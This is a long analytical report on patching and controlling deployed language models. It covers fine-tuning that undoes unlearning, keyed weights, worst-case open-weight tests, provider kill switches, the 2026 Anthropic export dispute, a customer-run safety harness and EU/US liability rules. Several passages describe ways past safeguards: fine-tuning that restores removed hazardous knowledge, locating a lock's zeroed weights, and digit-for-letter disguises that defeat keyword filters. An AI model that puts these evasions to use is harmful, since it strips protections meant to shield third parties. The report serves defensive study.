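Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row. In it, the provider keeps the deleted experts, puts them back before further fine-tuning so that they absorb most of the hazardous knowledge that returns, and then deletes them again. A customer has no deleted experts to put back, so the last row is closer to what would happen at the bank. In that row, ordinary fine-tuning restored roughly half to two-thirds of the biology knowledge that REX had removed, although the researchers had taken life-science material out of the training data. The same fine-tuning raised the cybersecurity scores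 to about 36%, still well below the original 51–59%.

For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the last row almost equals the second. This suggests that fine-tuning undid the clean-up, which had only adjusted existing weights, but did not restore what was lost with the deleted experts. Gemma 4 fits this pattern less closely. Still, deleting weights seems to have a more lasting effect than adjusting them, and the current method deletes too little. Jin and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker who fine-tuned on hazardous text would probably recover more.

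REX would let a provider sell two versions of one model, the full one to vetted laboratories and a reduced one to everybody else. As a side effect of the reduction, Qwen3.5's general exam score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health subjects. That loss might matter more to a hospital than to a bank.

### Weights that need a key

A provider could also distribute weights that barely work until somebody adds a missing piece. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, by Wang and colleagues, describes one such method, AdaLoc. It ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights, takes the top 5% as the key, and sets their weights to zero in the distributed file. Authorised users receive the missing values, ideally inside protected hardware.

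So small a part is enough because the damage multiplies from layer to layer. The researchers show, for a simplified network with L layers, that removing the largest 5% of the weights shrinks the variation in the output to at most

0.95ᴸ

of its previous bound. With 80 layers, that is under 2%, and a network whose output hardly varies can't tell one input from another.

Earlier schemes of this kind failed after updates because fine-tuning the rest of the network made it work without the key. AdaLoc avoids this by changing only the key's weights in every update and leaving the other 95% of the weights alone. When the researchers adapted an image classifier to a new task with 100 categories, its accuracy was 88.9% with the key and 1.0% without it, the same as guessing. With three earlier schemes, users without a key still got between 76% and 87% accuracy.

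For the bank's 70-billion-parameter model, the key would be 3.5 billion weights, or 7 gigabytes at 16 bits. Updates would be convenient because each new version would need only another 7 gigabytes, with no list of positions, since the same weights change each time. A stolen copy of the main file would be of little use. An attacker who fine-tuned a locked classifier on the same kind of data it was trained on, but a fifth as much, reached at most 6.1% accuracy on the 100-category task and 28.3% on the easier tasks, where guessing gives 10%.

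Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, and say that models that generate text may behave differently. They also do not consider attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key. Such attackers could locate the missing weights, which appear as zeros in the file.

A key also controls only who can use the model. If the bank gets the 7 gigabytes in readable form, it can alter the model as freely as any other. If the values stay inside protected hardware, the lock is as strong as that hardware. AdaLoc therefore adds protection against theft but doesn't make a model safer in the hands of an authorised customer.

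### Deciding on release as if the safeguards will fail

Given these results, a provider may do better to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and estimate how much harm the model could then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They gave it web browsing for biology and practice at hacking exercises for cybersecurity.

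The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the level that OpenAI's safety rules class as "High" risk. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but not by enough to substantially change what open models could do. OpenAI took these findings into account when it decided to publish the weights.

This test is more useful than another measurement of refusals because it doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving. OpenAI also knew the model better and had more computing power than most attackers would. But the result holds for the tools and training methods of 2025, and people can keep the weights indefinitely and attack them with later methods. Comparing a model with existing open models is also a weak check on total risk, which can keep growing if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous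 than the last, even though each decision looks reasonable.

Such tests were not standard practice at the time. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* had found no sign in public documents that developers of leading open models thoroughly tested them with safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

For open models released in 2026, Jin and colleagues' experiments offer a partial substitute. The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% on the WMDP biology questions and Gemma 4 scored 78.9%, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed either score. People can therefore get this level of background knowledge from these models without attacking them. The scores don't show how much either model could help with a real weapon, because the researchers didn't train the models for that purpose or give them tools. A customer choosing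 a 2026 model should ask whether its developer ran a worst-case test like OpenAI's, since a safety report on the unaltered checkpoint doesn't show what the model could do after someone alters it.

### Does resistance get in the way of useful changes?

A safeguard against fine-tuning could also hinder customers who have a good reason to fine-tune. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training two TAR models on economics texts. Economics scores rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in the model with the biology safeguard and from 58.6% to 62.8% in the one with the chemistry safeguard. Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed within about two points of where they were before the training.

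That is good news for customers whose subject is far from the protected one, but the researchers give no result for an unprotected model trained on the same texts, so the safeguard may have slowed the learning. They also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, ten times lower than in one of their attacks. They warn that the fine-tuned model may perform poorly if a customer's data contains some of the protected material. A vaccine laboratory could easily have this problem. The bank might too if the safeguard covered refusals, because its fraud team works with the kind of message the model is supposed to refuse to write.

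Filtered models should cause less trouble when fine-tuned, because filtering doesn't train the weights to resist change. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on encyclopedia articles, and the hazardous knowledge didn't return, whereas circuit breaking on its own soon stopped working. They were measuring whether the safeguard survived, and did not report whether the models learned the new material as well as an unfiltered model would.

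The provider's own later patches are a harder case, because a safeguard that makes certain changes to the weights difficult does so whoever makes them. Suppose a provider has hardened a model against learning about dangerous viruses, then finds that it gives doctors wrong advice about ordinary ones. To correct this, the provider would have to teach the model material very close to what TAR makes hard to learn. The provider could instead correct an unhardened copy and then harden it, but customers would get a new checkpoint with changes throughout the weights and would have to redo any fine-tuning of their own.

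Some experiments come close to measuring this. Adding circuit breaking to filtered models after pre-training made them more resistant to several attacks, so filtering at least doesn't block that kind of later safety training. With REX, the provider can restore the deleted experts and then keep improving the model. When Jin and colleagues did this, general exam scores rose by 1.5 to 1.8 points in the biology versions. AdaLoc allows repeated updates, but confining them to the key lowered accuracy on one language task by up to eight points compared with full fine-tuning.

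None of these tests a safety patch for a newly found fault on weights trained to resist tampering. A provider could run a simple experiment by applying the correction for the bank's hidden wording to a hardened model and an ordinary one, then comparing how much training each needs before the wording stops working. Until someone does this, a provider that hardens its weights risks making its own repairs harder, and determined attackers have so far overcome the protection.

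## How much control does the customer have?

Of the arrangements described so far, only a readable copy of the weights lets a customer refuse every update. With sealed weights or an AI Factory, the customer can run the model only as long as someone else permits it. A provider that can stop version 7 because of a dangerous fault can use the same mechanism to stop it over an unpaid bill, a change of policy or a government order.

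### Why a provider would want to force a fix

Safeguards still need work after a model is delivered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks, which would unlock a wide range of help the model is meant to refuse. For Fable 5, it therefore tried to make jailbreaks narrow or very hard to find, and relied on monitoring to catch and shut down the ones that worked. Monitoring and shutdown both happen after release, so a customer who blocks them has only the safeguards the model came with, while attackers keep learning.

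A fault often harms people other than the customer. If the hidden wording helps a criminal impersonate the hypothetical bank, the account holders who lose money never agreed to the bank's 90-day change calendar. The bank weighs certain disruption this week against a fraud that may never happen, and it knows less about the fault than the provider does. If a model could help people break into other companies' computers, a single customer's refusal to install the fix may be enough to cause that harm.

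### Why a customer would refuse

The customer knows what depends on the model. A forced update puts a component the bank has never tested into a working system, on a day the provider picked. The provider has never seen the bank's letters, so it can't know whether the new version garbles them. A bad forced update also reaches every customer at once, whereas if customers choose their own dates, some machines stay on the older, better version. The bank also can't read a file of weights to see what else has changed. The worst risk for the bank is that anyone who can give the provider orders, such as a government or a new owner, or who steals its signing keys, gains the provider's power over the bank's machines.

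The US government has made this case more bluntly than any bank. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in early June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their staff depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though exceptions can last up to a year.

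Taken literally, the memorandum rules out a leased key, since a provider could disable the model by declining to renew it. It might also rule out an AI Factory run by AWS's staff, although agencies may rely on "contractual clauses", so a promise never to disable the model could be enough. The memorandum does allow safety fixes if the government approves them. That leaves the questions of who approves a fix and how long approval may take, and an agency that can approve one in a day gives up very little safety.

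The provider's power to stop a model should also be considered separately from its power to alter one. If the provider stops the bank's model, everybody notices and staff go back to templates, but if it swaps the weights, letters may get slightly worse without anybody knowing why. The bank could reasonably let the provider block a version with a named, serious fault, while keeping the right to test any replacement. An army unit might not let the provider stop or alter its model during an operation, because a faulty model may be better than none.

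### What power did Anthropic have inside the Pentagon?

A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows how hard it is for a customer to be sure what power a provider still has. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and in March the department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

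The contract contained the restrictions, but the government also worried about technical ones. At a hearing in May, its lawyer said the military feared "an operational veto" and limits inside the software that the government didn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported an earlier court filing in which the company said that it couldn't see a deployed model and had no kill switch, and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

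Anthropic's answer addresses only half of the worry. A provider with no access after delivery can still have trained the model beforehand to refuse certain requests, and it will keep refusing them without any connection. Testing before deployment can reveal this, but only if somebody thinks to try those requests. Also, if Anthropic needs permission to change Claude on a classified network, it needs permission even to correct a dangerous fault there.

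In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, holding that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk. A month earlier another judge had blocked a separate designation under a different law, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). These rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier and don't settle how much control a supplier should keep over a deployed model.

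### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, a week after Trump's memorandum, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models, wherever those people were and even if they were Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

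The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, whose cloud business now installs Claude in customers' buildings. A customer with an AI Factory therefore depends on two companies that may disagree about whether a model is safe to run.

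Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after authorising a partial return of Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards in the meantime, so the order may have made the models safer. But it could also have obstructed the repair, since Rozenshtein points out that a control on foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

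The government can also delay customers' access to a new model. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners because the government had asked it to, and the administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The executive order behind the new system disclaims any mandatory licensing. But by October the administration had still not published its framework, so customers such as banks couldn't plan around it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the models the framework covers as one of the things outsiders don't know.

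### What the order would have done to an on-site model

No customer had Claude in its own data centre in June, so the effect on such a customer can only be inferred. The government's legal position would probably have been stronger for a factory outside the United States. Rozenshtein doubts that using a hosted model from abroad counts as an export, since the weights never leave the provider's servers. But if the model is installed in a foreign data centre, the weights have crossed the border. No standing export category covers them, because the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created one, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes. The Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter.

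A factory in an American bank might have avoided this, because the bank knows who its employees are and could have limited the model to US nationals if Anthropic and the government had trusted its checks. The table gives the likely outcomes.

| Installation | Likely effect of the June order |
|---|---|
| AI Factory abroad | The model stops for nearly everyone |
| AI Factory in a US bank | The model stops, unless the bank may keep it for verified US nationals |
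| Sealed weights with a 7-day lease, renewed daily | The model runs for 6 or 7 days, then stops for 12 or 13 |
| Sealed weights with a 30-day lease, renewed daily | The model can run throughout, unless the provider sends an emergency stop |
| Readable copy of the weights | The model runs until the customer stops it |

Restoring the model might also have taken longer on site. Anthropic restored Fable 5 through its own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A factory runs on Bedrock, so AWS would have had to act too.

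Cornelißen lists what AWS and Anthropic still decide on a customer's site, such as who runs the machines and which models each country gets. The list largely matches the companies' own documents, but the customer has a say in the nationality and security clearance of the staff who run the factory.

Cornelißen also found no independent test of AWS's promise that its operators can't reach customers' data, and a legally binding promise doesn't show that the hardware works. Both companies are American, so the US CLOUD Act can require them to hand over data they control. Neither company explained in its announcement how this applies to data that AWS says it can't reach. An AI Factory still gives a bank much more assurance than a hosted service does about who can read its letters, but almost none about what happens if the provider has to stop.

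### Filters the customer runs itself

A customer without the provider's training data, or even without the weights, can still put its own safeguards around a model. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tested a set of them. The researchers, who work at Intel, built a harness (software that surrounds a model) from four parts:

- Keyword rules look for signs of a jailbreak or a harmful subject in the prompt and give it a risk score from 0 to 4.
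- When a rule matches, the harness adds guidance on that subject to the model's instructions.
- The harness puts tags around any untrusted document and tells the model to treat the contents as data, a technique called spotlighting.
- If the risk score is high and the model still replies with steps, code or quantities, the harness replaces the reply with a short refusal.

The harness is about 200 lines of Python and makes no network calls, so it would work at an air-gapped site. To improve it, a second model reads up to eight failures and proposes one change. Software rejects proposals that openly weaken safety and tests the rest on separate prompts. It keeps a change only if harmful replies don't increase and refusals of harmless prompts stay about the same or fall. In the first run, two of eleven proposals passed. The software saves every version, so a customer can restore any earlier one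 exactly.

In their broadest test, Khan and colleagues ran six models on 300 prompts, including 225 attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that got a reply AI judges rated unsafe.

| Model | No harness | Spotlighting only | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
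| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |

The full harness made a statistically significant difference only for MAI Code and Gemma, the two weakest models. These were two of eighteen comparisons, with one run each, so chance may partly explain the results. Spotlighting has better support, because by itself it stopped all six models from following instructions hidden in documents. The test prompts asked for a summary of a customer's message, which is almost exactly what the bank's staff do. But the bank's hidden wording switches off refusals instead of giving the model an instruction, so the bank would have to check that spotlighting works against it.

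The harness led to over-refusal, and attempts to reduce it created a new weakness. In an early test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 42.3% of harmless tool-using tasks without the harness and 61.5% with it, though a later test with better judging found no overall increase in refusals of harmless prompts. To limit refusals, the harness instructed the model to be helpful whenever the keyword rules flagged nothing. Attackers could evade those rules by disguising words, for example by replacing letters with digits. This cut the share of attacks the rules caught from 38.7% to 0.4%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 then completed 16% of disguised harmful tasks with the harness and none without it.

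Rewording the instruction brought that figure back to zero. But removing or rewording it made all four models in that test refuse more harmless tool-using tasks, by 4 to 28 percentage points. These rates are rough because they come from at most 25 tasks per model. They still suggest that the bank should start with spotlighting, test its own model, and add more rules only if the tests show they are needed.

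### Logs that an outsider can check

Filters work better if the bank can later find out what the model wrote and which weights wrote it. Ordinary logs are enough for the bank's own investigations, but an outsider may suspect the bank of editing them. The signed provenance certificates that Vinjam and Narukulla propose for each answer are meant to settle such doubts. To check a disputed letter, an auditor would confirm that:

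1. the security chip's own certificate traces back to its manufacturer;
2. the chip's signature on the record is valid;
3. the chip's measurements of the server's software match a known good version;
4. the hash of the weights matches the one the provider published;
5. the hash of the disputed text matches the hash of the answer in the record.

The fourth check fails if the bank fine-tuned the model or reduced its weights to 4-bit precision. The bank would then need to register a hash of its own version with an independent party before any dispute. The fifth fails if an employee changed even a comma before posting the letter, so the bank has to keep the model's draft as well as the final version. Vinjam and Narukulla want larger shared machines to keep audit logs for at least seven years. They report no trial of the certificates.

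With a working scheme, neither the provider nor the bank could easily misrepresent which version was in use when a fraud occurred. The provider could show that version 7 wrote the message a month after version 8 was released, or the bank could show that it had already installed the fix.

### Testing updates and keeping a second model

The right to test an update is of little use unless the old version can keep running during the test, as it can at the bank. The bank should withhold some of its test letters from the provider, so that nobody can tune a new version to pass them. If an update does badly on those letters, the bank has specific grounds for rejecting it.

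A customer that can lose its model also needs a replacement it has already tried. In June, Anthropic's customers had a few hours to respond. The Pentagon had much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth said the military would stop using Claude "immediately" but allowed a six-month phase-out to avoid disrupting critical operations. Scientific American, writing about Claude's use on classified networks, explained that even a summarising tool becomes hard to remove once people have connected it to other software.

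A sensible fallback for the bank would be an open model from a different developer, already on disk, because an older version from the same provider might share the hidden-wording fault. Once a quarter, the bank could run a day's letters through the fallback and let a few employees use it. The bank also has to test its filters with the fallback. When Khan and colleagues moved their first harness from Claude Haiku 4.5, the model they had tuned it on, to GPT-5.3-Codex, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.0% to 13.3%. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it appeared in every kind of harmful request they tried.

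### Open weights give independence without a right to repairs

Nobody could have switched off a downloaded open model in June, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A government can still try to stop the next release.

The developer is also independent of the bank. Unless a contract requires it, the developer doesn't have to fix the model, and may have moved on to another one. The bank then has to find faults itself, by reading public reports or attacking its own copy, and hire somebody to write a patch. An open model suits a bank that is willing to pay for this work, but is risky for one that chose it mainly to save money. A bank can avoid some of the risk by using a supported model for daily work and an open one as the fallback, since it would then depend on the unsupported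 weights only during an outage.

### The bank's decisions

The bank holds a readable copy of the model, so it can decide on its own when to change versions, who may use the model, which filters surround it and how long to keep the logs. It can switch the letter tool off in minutes, and it can choose a fallback and practise using it. If it moved to an AI Factory, it would still choose the users and filters but could no longer keep an old version running.

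The bank needs the provider to supply corrected weights, early warning of faults and the attack prompts used to test whether a fix works. The provider also has to publish hashes for provenance certificates to work. If the bank ever accepted sealed weights, it and the provider would have to agree beforehand on which faults justify stopping a version, how much notice the bank gets and who can extend a lease during an outage.

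Neither the bank nor the provider controls how soon a criminal discovers the hidden wording, or what a government does. If the bank were outside the United States, an export order could prevent an American provider from sending it version 8 after the fix was ready. The bank would then know about the fault but could only filter the model or switch it off.

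## Who is legally responsible for keeping the model up to date?

If the hypothetical bank keeps running a faulty model and someone is harmed, its contract with the provider can set how the two split the cost. Legal responsibility also depends on legislation and the courts, because a contract can't take away the rights of an account holder who never signed it.

### What the contracts promise

The "Licensed Materials" section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, doesn't oblige OpenAI to supply updates or customers to install them. It covers software, containers, data and other works that customers install on their own machines. Customers may copy these materials and use them with OpenAI's services only, but may not modify them or pass them on. OpenAI can end the licence by written notice, with no minimum notice period, and the customer must then delete every copy.

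The section doesn't mention model weights either. "Data" could include them, but the section allows use only with OpenAI's services, which suits a coding tool or a connector better than a model that works by itself. If the section did cover a checkpoint, the bank would not be allowed to fine-tune it or write its own patch, and even making a 4-bit copy might count as a forbidden modification. The bank would have to rely on OpenAI for every repair but would have no right to receive one.

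The materials also fall under the liability limits in OpenAI's main contract. The version published in May 2025 let OpenAI update its services but didn't guarantee that it would correct defects. With some exceptions, such as gross negligence, neither side could owe the other more than the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The customer also had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brought a claim over an application the customer had built. That would include the bank's letter tool, so the bank could end up paying if an account holder sued OpenAI over a forged letter. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* (2026) confirms that the contract still excluded indirect losses in August 2026.

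Open licences give the customer much more freedom but no more help. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss, lets anybody alter the weights and use them indefinitely, but supplies them "as is". An earlier licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, which covered the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, told users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". The developer could hardly have enforced this because it had no list of users. A bank halfway through a 30-day test could also argue that its efforts were reasonable.

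| | OpenAI's Licensed Materials | Apache 2.0 | CreativeML Open RAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the customer alter them? | No | Yes | Yes, except for listed harmful uses |
| Must the provider supply fixes? | No duty stated | No | No |
| Must the customer install fixes? | No duty stated | No | Reasonable efforts |
| Can the provider end the customer's use? | Yes, by written notice | Not in normal use | Only for use that breaches the licence |

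Commercial offers for customers' own sites may not fill this gap, because it is unclear how quickly a fix would reach an AI Factory or one of Google's air-gapped systems. A bank that buys from Mistral or Cohere can at least ask for a deadline for fixes in its contract.

Such a contract could borrow from OpenAI's terms, which promise to cover customers against certain copyright claims unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A provider could agree to cover losses from a known fault only for customers who install the fix within, say, ten days. In exchange, the bank should ask for a deadline by which the provider has to supply the fix, since otherwise only the bank has a reason to act quickly.

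### What the AI Act requires of a provider

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers directly. Since August 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep its technical documentation up to date, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models released under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

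None of this obliges the provider of an ordinary model to correct a fault. Providers of the largest models probably do have to release fixes as part of their duty to reduce systemic risks, but that duty doesn't require customers to install them. The European Commission, which gained enforcement powers in August 2026, can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. AWS could carry out such an order in an AI Factory. If people have downloaded the model, the provider could only stop offering it and ask them to delete their copies.

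A customer who modifies a model can also become a provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold for this at modifications that use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The customer then takes on the provider's duties, but only for the modification.

The bank is nowhere near that threshold. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so if the provider trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, it used

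6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the bank fine-tunes on 5,000 letters of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, it processes 7.5 million tokens, which takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is more than 600,000 times higher. Yet fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples has severely weakened some models' refusals, so the amount of computation, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to whether a modification has made a model less safe.

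### The Cyber Resilience Act and security updates

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to imposing a duty to update. It covers software and hardware products that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, when most of the law starts to apply, a manufacturer must set a support period for each new product. This is normally at least five years, but can be shorter if people will use the product for less time. During that period, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates, usually free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from new features.

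If that last rule were applied to language models, providers would have to issue the separate safety releases that many customers want. A provider could argue that separation isn't feasible for weights, but that argument would be hard to make for a filter rule.

The Act also lets a software maker fix only its newest version, provided that users of older versions can move to it for free and don't have to pay to adapt their hardware or software. This could save a provider from preparing the same correction for six old models. But if the newest model is twice as large and the bank would need more chips to run it, the provider presumably has to correct the old one.

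The Act may not cover a bare checkpoint, because it defines software in terms of computer code and a checkpoint is mostly a long list of numbers. The program that runs the checkpoint is plainly software. Coverage also depends on the kind of fault. The bank's hidden wording looks like a security vulnerability because it lets an attacker switch off a protection, but a model that gives bad medical advice to an honest user has a safety fault, which may fall outside the Act.

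The bank's version predates the December 2027 date, so the duty to supply updates doesn't cover it unless somebody substantially modifies it after that date. The Act's reporting duty already applies to products in use. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers actively exploiting a vulnerability has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, and also to inform affected users. The provider's testers found the hidden wording before any known attack, so this duty wouldn't yet apply to the fault in the bank's version.

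### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble links the Act to the Product Liability Directive. According to Prighter's *Recital 31*, the Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates, and the Directive can make them pay for damage caused by a lack of updates. The Directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

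Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that enter the EU market or first go into use there after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. The bank received its checkpoint months ago, so the 1985 directive still governs that checkpoint. Lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a product under the 1985 directive.

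The new Directive settles that point. Its preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. But the preamble does not count mere information as a product, and an AI system is more than a model. A provider that delivers only a checkpoint could therefore argue that the product is the letter tool, which the bank assembled from the checkpoint and its own software. The bank would then be a manufacturer, because the Directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as one. The provider could still be liable for supplying a defective component.

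For hosted models, the uncertainty is whether the Directive applies. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* explains that the Directive covers software supplied as an online service but not genuine services, and treats the line between them as a key issue for the courts.

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2024) covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work; and the loss or corruption of personal data files. An account holder who types a password into a forged page and loses €5,000 probably can't claim, because the loss is purely financial. The bank can't claim because it is a company. Both would have to rely on other national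 law or a contract. The Directive would matter far more to a hospital, where an out-of-date model can injure a patient.

Liability for missing updates depends mainly on whether they were within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product entered the market. It loses that defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety and supplying them was within its control. Having "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades" is enough for control, so a provider can't avoid responsibility just because the machine is on someone else's premises. The preamble makes an exception where the owner doesn't install an update the manufacturer has supplied. It also states that the Directive creates no obligation to provide updates, so a provider may stop issuing fixes whenever its contract allows, but it risks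 having to pay for the harm that follows.

A contract can't limit these rights, so an "as is" clause or a cap of twelve months' fees doesn't bind an injured person. People can bring claims for ten years after the product enters the market, or up to 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, while a provider might support a model for only a year or two. An ordinary update doesn't restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does.

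If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the provider or the bank to disclose relevant evidence, such as the bank's logs or the provider's test results. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also ease the burden of proof when the technology makes a case excessively difficult to prove. A claimant doesn't have to explain the inner workings of a 70-billion-parameter model.

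### American law and the bills before Congress

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. A claimant can usually argue that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Purely financial losses are hard to recover under product liability law, so a fraud victim would more likely sue for negligence or rely on banking law.

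Many states recognise a duty to warn after a sale. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a seller has that duty if a reasonable person in its position would give a warning. This depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, who presumably don't know of the risk.
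- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

A provider that licensed its model to the bank easily meets the second and third conditions, since it has the bank's address and the bank can switch the model off. A developer can't identify strangers who have downloaded its model, though it could post a notice where they got the files. Under the same summary, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller has voluntarily started one. American courts may therefore expect a provider to warn the bank but not to write a patch.

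Several proposals in Congress would change developers' liability. None of them was law in early December 2026.

The proposed SAFE AI Act would matter most here. Three members of the House, including one Republican, released an outline of it on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

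That rule seems to fit an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers better than it fits the bank's letter tool. If a criminal tricks the model into writing a forged message, a court would have to decide whether the message was the model's unintended action or the criminal's intended one. The proposal also concerns frontier models, so it might not apply to a 70-billion-parameter one. The final text would need to settle whether a developer remains liable for a locally deployed version that it has already corrected and asked the customer to replace. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the wording.

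Other proposals divide responsibility differently. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Congresswoman Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described what appears to be the same proposal as a draft. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that a bipartisan group of senators wanted both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses them. Including users could matter a great deal to a bank that left a known fault in place.

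Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act would instead let states adopt stronger rules. The choice could affect customers as much as developers, because a broad enough override might displace some of the state law that now lets injured people sue.

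The FRONTIER Act is further along than these drafts. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An audit might reveal that a developer is slow to fix its models, but wouldn't by itself compensate anybody.

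### If the provider offered no fix

Suppose the bank is in the EU and received its model after 8 December 2026. A criminal uses the hidden wording to make the letter tool produce a forged message. An account holder opens the message's attachment, which wipes the family's photographs. The new Directive covers this loss of personal data.

In the first version of the case, the provider's testers knew of the fault but the provider never sent a correction. Under terms like OpenAI's, the provider may not have broken its contract with the bank. The account holder would still have a good claim against the provider if the court accepts that the model is a product or a component of one. The fault was in the weights at delivery, so the provider can't argue that it arose later. The criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce the provider's liability to the account holder.

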